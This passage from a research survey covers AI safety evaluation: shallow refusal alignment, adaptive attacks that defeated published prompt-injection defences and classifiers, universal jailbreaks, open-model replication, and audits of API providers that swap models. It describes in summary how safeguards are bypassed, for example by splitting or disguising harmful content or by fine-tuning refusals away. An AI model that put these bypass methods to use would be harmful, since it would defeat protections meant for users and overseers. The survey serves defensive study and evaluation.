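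A plausible reason is that a base model can already finish a refusal once the reply has begun with an apology, so training has little error to correct after the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) states this as a theorem, in which the corrections stay concentrated on early positions throughout training. Training leaves the base model's ability to continue a harmful opening unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the same concentration arises with instruction tuning, RLHF and the related method DPO, because all three train a model to predict one token after another.

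If protection sits in the first few words, it should also be easy to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and calls deeper alignment an open challenge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and state a decision before it answers, instead of trying to spread the protection out. The training then affects the whole assessment and no longer depends on a fragile opening phrase. Outsiders can compare an aligned model with its base version only where the developer has published both, so it is less certain how far the finding holds for the largest commercial models.

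### Defences against adaptive attackers

The 2023 control experiment implies that a defence that stops a weak attack may not stop any others. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attackers, who knew they faced a defence and kept adjusting to it, and gave them plenty of computing power.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
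| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON if the attacker knows its design; Data Sentinel failed in every trial |

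The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was originally reported as 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. People did even better than programs in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, where more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the same scenarios.

These percentages show whether a defence can be broken but don't measure the effort required. The rows aren't strictly comparable because each defence had its own test. Some attackers also received feedback that a real service can withhold, such as a filter's confidence score after every attempt.

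Nasr and colleagues also explain why training on known attacks failed. Work on image classifiers had already shown that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those particular attacks. Training makes a model robust to new attacks only if it keeps generating attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only to the kinds of attack it generates.

### What training achieves and what safeguards add

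OpenAI now trains its models roughly in this way, with an automated attacker that keeps producing new attacks. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production safeguards and so measure the trained model alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had played no part in training, so memorisation is less likely to explain the results. But OpenAI's attackers wrote those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which favours Astra in the comparison.

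Resistance to prompt injection in OpenAI's internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a big improvement in the average, but the worst case depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 0.21% failure rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. In an outside test by the company Gray Swan, using attacks from its public competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra version in that test had safeguards enabled, so its result can't be attributed to training alone.

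The other main approach leaves the model unchanged and adds classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran an automated test with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. Jailbreaks are designed to get past trained refusals, so training should do worst on this kind of test. Adding the classifiers also led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation.

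Classifiers do well here, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, and differences between the tests help explain this. Most of the filters Nasr and colleagues broke were small models that checked the prompt for signs of an attack. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned much larger language models, used one of them to check the output as it appeared, and defended only a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction. Their human attackers also had to find a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in that subject. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours, although the prototype they attacked also refused far more harmless requests than later versions.

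*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past the classifiers by splitting up or disguising the harmful content. Disguising the content makes the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A newer system checks each reply together with the request that led to it, and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. About 1,700 hours of attacks on it revealed one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

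That last result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The older system had 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new one would be expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

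Independent testers report much the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' models with their cooperation. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but that the work involved had grown. Getting answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may soon stop being the right measure of how hard a model is to attack.

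The protection is also narrow. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, attributes the progress more to companies' targeted investment in classifiers and extra training than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

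Wider protection would probably cause more false alarms. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic writes that it chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers, so they will block some harmless work. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

None of this helps much with open models. Anyone with the weights can switch off the classifiers, and AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals too. The developer can't fix a weakness after release because other people already have copies of the model.

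## Replication, user studies and audits of live services

Open weights also have the benefit of letting outsiders study the model closely. In 2023, the best-known vision-language model that could read several images in a row, Google DeepMind's Flamingo, was closed.

### OpenFlamingo, a copy of a closed model

In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) describe rebuilding Flamingo from publicly available components. DeepMind had kept Flamingo's weights, training data and code private. Gao and her colleagues argue that this stopped academics from studying, for example, how image data scraped from the web affects a model's safety.

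Flamingo reads a document of alternating images and text and then continues the text, so a user can teach it a task by example. Given four captioned photos and a fifth without a caption, it writes the missing caption. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

OpenFlamingo connects a CLIP image encoder to an open language model. Both are frozen, so training does not change their weights. The encoder turns each image into vectors, and a small trained module condenses them. New cross-attention layers are inserted among the language model's own layers. At each token, these layers average the image vectors, weighted by relevance, and add the result to the language model's internal state. They are trained on next-token prediction, so they learn to extract the information from the latest image that helps predict the next token.

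Flamingo's training data were private too, so the replication used two public collections: LAION-2B, with two billion captioned images, and Multimodal C4, with 101 million sequences of web text and images. The five finished models have 3 to 9 billion parameters (weights). Averaged over seven datasets and five different numbers of examples, they reached 80% to 89% of the scores of the corresponding Flamingo models. The largest did best:

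| Dataset and task | Flamingo-9B, no example images | OpenFlamingo-9B, no example images | Flamingo-9B, 32 examples | OpenFlamingo-9B, 32 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, captions | 79.4 | 79.5 | 106.3 | 99.5 |
| Flickr-30K, captions | 61.5 | 59.5 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| VQAv2, questions | 51.8 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| OK-VQA, questions needing outside knowledge | 44.7 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
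| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 31.8 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| VizWiz, questions from blind users | 28.8 | 27.5 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| HatefulMemes, spotting hateful memes | 57.0 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 53.8 |

OpenFlamingo is weakest at in-context learning, which was the reason for choosing Flamingo to copy. On VQAv2, 32 examples raised Flamingo's score by 8.6 points and OpenFlamingo's by 0.6. The percentages also overstate OpenFlamingo's performance on hateful memes, where guessing scores 50. With 32 examples, it got 85% of Flamingo's score but only 28% of Flamingo's margin over guessing.

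Gao and colleagues suspect the training data, since most of the sequences had few images. They can't be sure, because the replication used a different language model as well as different data. In smaller experiments, swapping one language model for another of similar size raised the VQAv2 score by about 9 points. Leaving the vectors for two special marker tokens at their random starting values, as was done in the 4-billion-parameter models, lowered the score by 12 points.

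An outsider who has a model's weights can compute gradients for an attack, fine-tune the model, compare it with the language model inside it, and repeat a test years later on the same system. These tests don't show that the closed original has the same weaknesses, even if the two models have similar benchmark scores. The attack images that Schaeffer and colleagues made for one open model rarely worked on another.

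The OpenFlamingo report says little about safety. The models had no safety fine-tuning, and the report warns that they carry the same risks as their underlying language models and may produce inappropriate output. It thanks several people, including Nicholas Carlini, for helping assess the risks of the first release, but gives no results. Other groups soon fine-tuned OpenFlamingo into the assistants Otter and Multimodal-GPT. The 2023 report called the project active and promised more models, but none seem to have followed.

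### AdaVision, a search for mistakes

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that helps testers find a model's ordinary mistakes using only its outputs, not its weights. AdaVision searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web, whereas a fixed benchmark can reveal only the mistakes a model makes on the benchmark's own images.

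Suppose that someone wants to test a detector on stop signs.

1. The person types "stop sign". CLIP turns the phrase into a vector, and AdaVision fetches the images whose vectors are closest.
2. The detector runs on these images, and the person marks some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic.
3. AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favouring failures, and blends their vectors with the vector for "stop sign". The next search therefore returns stop signs that look like the ones the detector missed.
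4. A small classifier, retrained after each round, guesses which new images are failures and puts those first.

When a topic stops producing new failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. Its prompts combine a request, such as one for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, with earlier topics that produced many failures.

Gao and colleagues tested whether steering by failures helps by retrieving 100 images for each of 12 broad topics, once with steering and once using only the topic's name. Steering found significantly more failures, and the gap grew after the first few. One of the researchers labelled all the images.

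Gao and colleagues also tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested a leading image classifier, sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested a captioning model from Alibaba. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes using AdaVision and the same time using a plain search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. A topic counted as a bug once it had 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 people found at least one bug and 12 found two or more, while with the plain search, 16 found at least one and one person found two or more.

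Some of the bugs clearly matter in practice, such as the detector missing stop signs partly covered in snow. Others show what a model was relying on, such as the classifier's tendency to predict a microwave wherever there was a kitchen countertop. The user study can't show whether topic suggestions, automatic labels or steering helped, because the plain search lacked all three. The 12-topic experiment is better evidence for steering itself.

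Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with DOMINO, an automatic method that groups a model's errors on a benchmark and writes a caption for each group. If a caption describes a real weakness, the model should also fail on new images that fit it. For six kinds of object, they took five topics from each method and labelled 50 new images per topic. The table shows how often the models failed.

| Source of topics | ViT-H/14, a large classifier | ResNet-50, a weaker one |
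| --- | --- | --- |
| Just the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| DOMINO, original captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| DOMINO, captions from a newer model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These rates leave out DOMINO's incoherent captions (one was "a photo of skiing at sandal"), which made up 62% of the original kind and 33% of the newer kind. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because AdaVision had up to 20 minutes of human effort per object and billions of images to search, while DOMINO had only the benchmark's errors. The 28.5% failure rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, because people picked those topics for being hard.

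Gao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could fix mistakes without causing new ones. They fine-tuned the large classifier on 600 images from the 30 AdaVision topics and, for comparison, on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects. They also checked 19 control topics where a crude fix might make the model worse. For example, a model that has learned to predict "banana" in kitchens might stop recognising microwaves.

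| Accuracy on | Before | After ordinary pictures | After AdaVision images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New images of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other weak topics for the same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the original benchmark | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The fix worked and did no visible harm elsewhere. About half of the gain on the 30 topics would have come from any extra pictures of the objects. The ImageNet score held steady partly because the researchers had chosen training settings that did little damage to it. They ran the fix only once, on six kinds of object in one large model. Nobody measured how quickly people could find new bugs in the repaired model, which would have been a harder test.

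### Model Equality Testing

The participants' findings about Google's detector apply to the version Google was running that week. Findings about a language model behind an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send prompts and receive text, also apply to the version tested. The company running the model may quantize it (store its weights less precisely to save money), fine-tune it, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made. Users see only the text, and often nobody tells them about these changes.

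In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues treat the audit of an API as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The auditor collects replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Replies vary from one run to the next, so the auditor can't simply check that they are identical.

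The test needs a measure of how alike two replies are, which statisticians call a kernel. The one that worked best counts the positions at which two replies match. Take three-word replies to a question about the weather. The trusted copy writes "cold and wet" and "cold and dry", and the API writes "warm and wet" and "warm and dry". Each pair matches in two positions. Across the two sources, the four possible pairings match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The test then computes

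score = matches within the trusted set + matches within the API set − 2 × matches between the sets

which gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sets came from the same source, the score would be zero on average.

To see whether a score of 1 is unusually high, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the sets and recompute the score. The two other ways to divide these four replies into pairs give scores of 1 and −2. A score of 1 is therefore not unusual, and the auditor needs many more replies, even though the API in this example looks quite different.

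Counting matches by position also misses some differences between models. A model that writes "cold and wet" half the time and "warm and dry" the other half uses each word in each position as often as one that splits evenly between "cold and dry" and "warm and wet", so the test cannot distinguish them, however many samples it uses. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because, with few samples, the kernel detected real changes more often than more thorough kernels did.

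In simulations, Gao and her coauthors used 25 prompts with an average of 10 replies each, and set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but power varied a lot from case to case. The test detected 8-bit quantization every time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. It always detected a swap to a model from another family.

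They then audited 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Running a model at half precision is a common and mostly harmless saving, so they flagged a service only if it differed from the model at both full and half precision. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

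A service flagged by the test isn't necessarily worse than the original model. On a set of programming problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at full precision solved 67%. Among the flagged versions, Fireworks's solved 68%, Amazon's 52%, Groq's 26% and Perplexity's 6%. By the test's measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

Passing the test does not show that a service is faithful. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind, and the change it disclosed was quantization. Under the audit's conditions, the test would have caught 8-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

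### Later audits

Much of the later work deals with providers that might be trying to hide a model substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider could mix genuine and substituted replies at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this mixing and notes that honest choices, such as a default system prompt, shift all of a service's replies, whereas a model substituted only some of the time produces individual replies that look odd.

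The 2024 test is also too expensive to run every day because it needs so many queries. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. This is 1,000 times cheaper and can detect one step of fine-tuning, but only some services reveal the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need them, and its method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. It uses prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can alter the output a lot. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from their answers to requests for something random, such as a favourite number.

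Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without saying how they get it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller) from three popular resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed this identity check. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

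Zhang and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had substituted models. It missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of endpoints that had none. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers passed the identification check but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The cause of the gap is unknown.

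### What a silent change does to an earlier evaluation

An evaluation describes the system that was tested, so its results may no longer apply if a company later changes the model under the same name. Even a narrow update can affect unrelated outputs. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia text changed enough for their test to detect the difference.

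Testing a model through a reseller can understate or overstate its risk. Zhang and colleagues ran the same jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google and through the resellers, and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. Google's service scored 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the risk. On another jailbreak, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official service. The resellers' lower Gemini scores may just reflect poorer answers, since the same endpoints did so badly on medicine.

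Saving a large sample of replies during an evaluation is an easy precaution. An auditor can later use them as the trusted set, even for closed models. If the test finds a difference, the evaluation should be repeated, but the difference doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

In the medical red-teaming study, the rate of inappropriate responses varied with the version of ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers to write realistic prompts that might expose the model's weaknesses. They ran 376 prompts on four versions, and medically trained reviewers judged all 1,504 responses. The reviewers found 20.1% inappropriate overall, with rates ranging from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. In one case, GPT-3.5 put a pregnant patient's due date three months after her last period. Because the participants were looking for failures, these rates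 are probably higher than in everyday use.

GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response to 279 of the prompts, and for 81 of those at least one newer version did not. Some of these reversals must be chance, since each version answered each prompt only once and the newer versions had three opportunities to fail. Still, a hospital that had checked those prompts on GPT-3.5 couldn't have assumed that an upgrade would handle them equally well. Chang and colleagues tested most of the versions in late 2023 and warn that later changes to the models may make their results impossible to reproduce.
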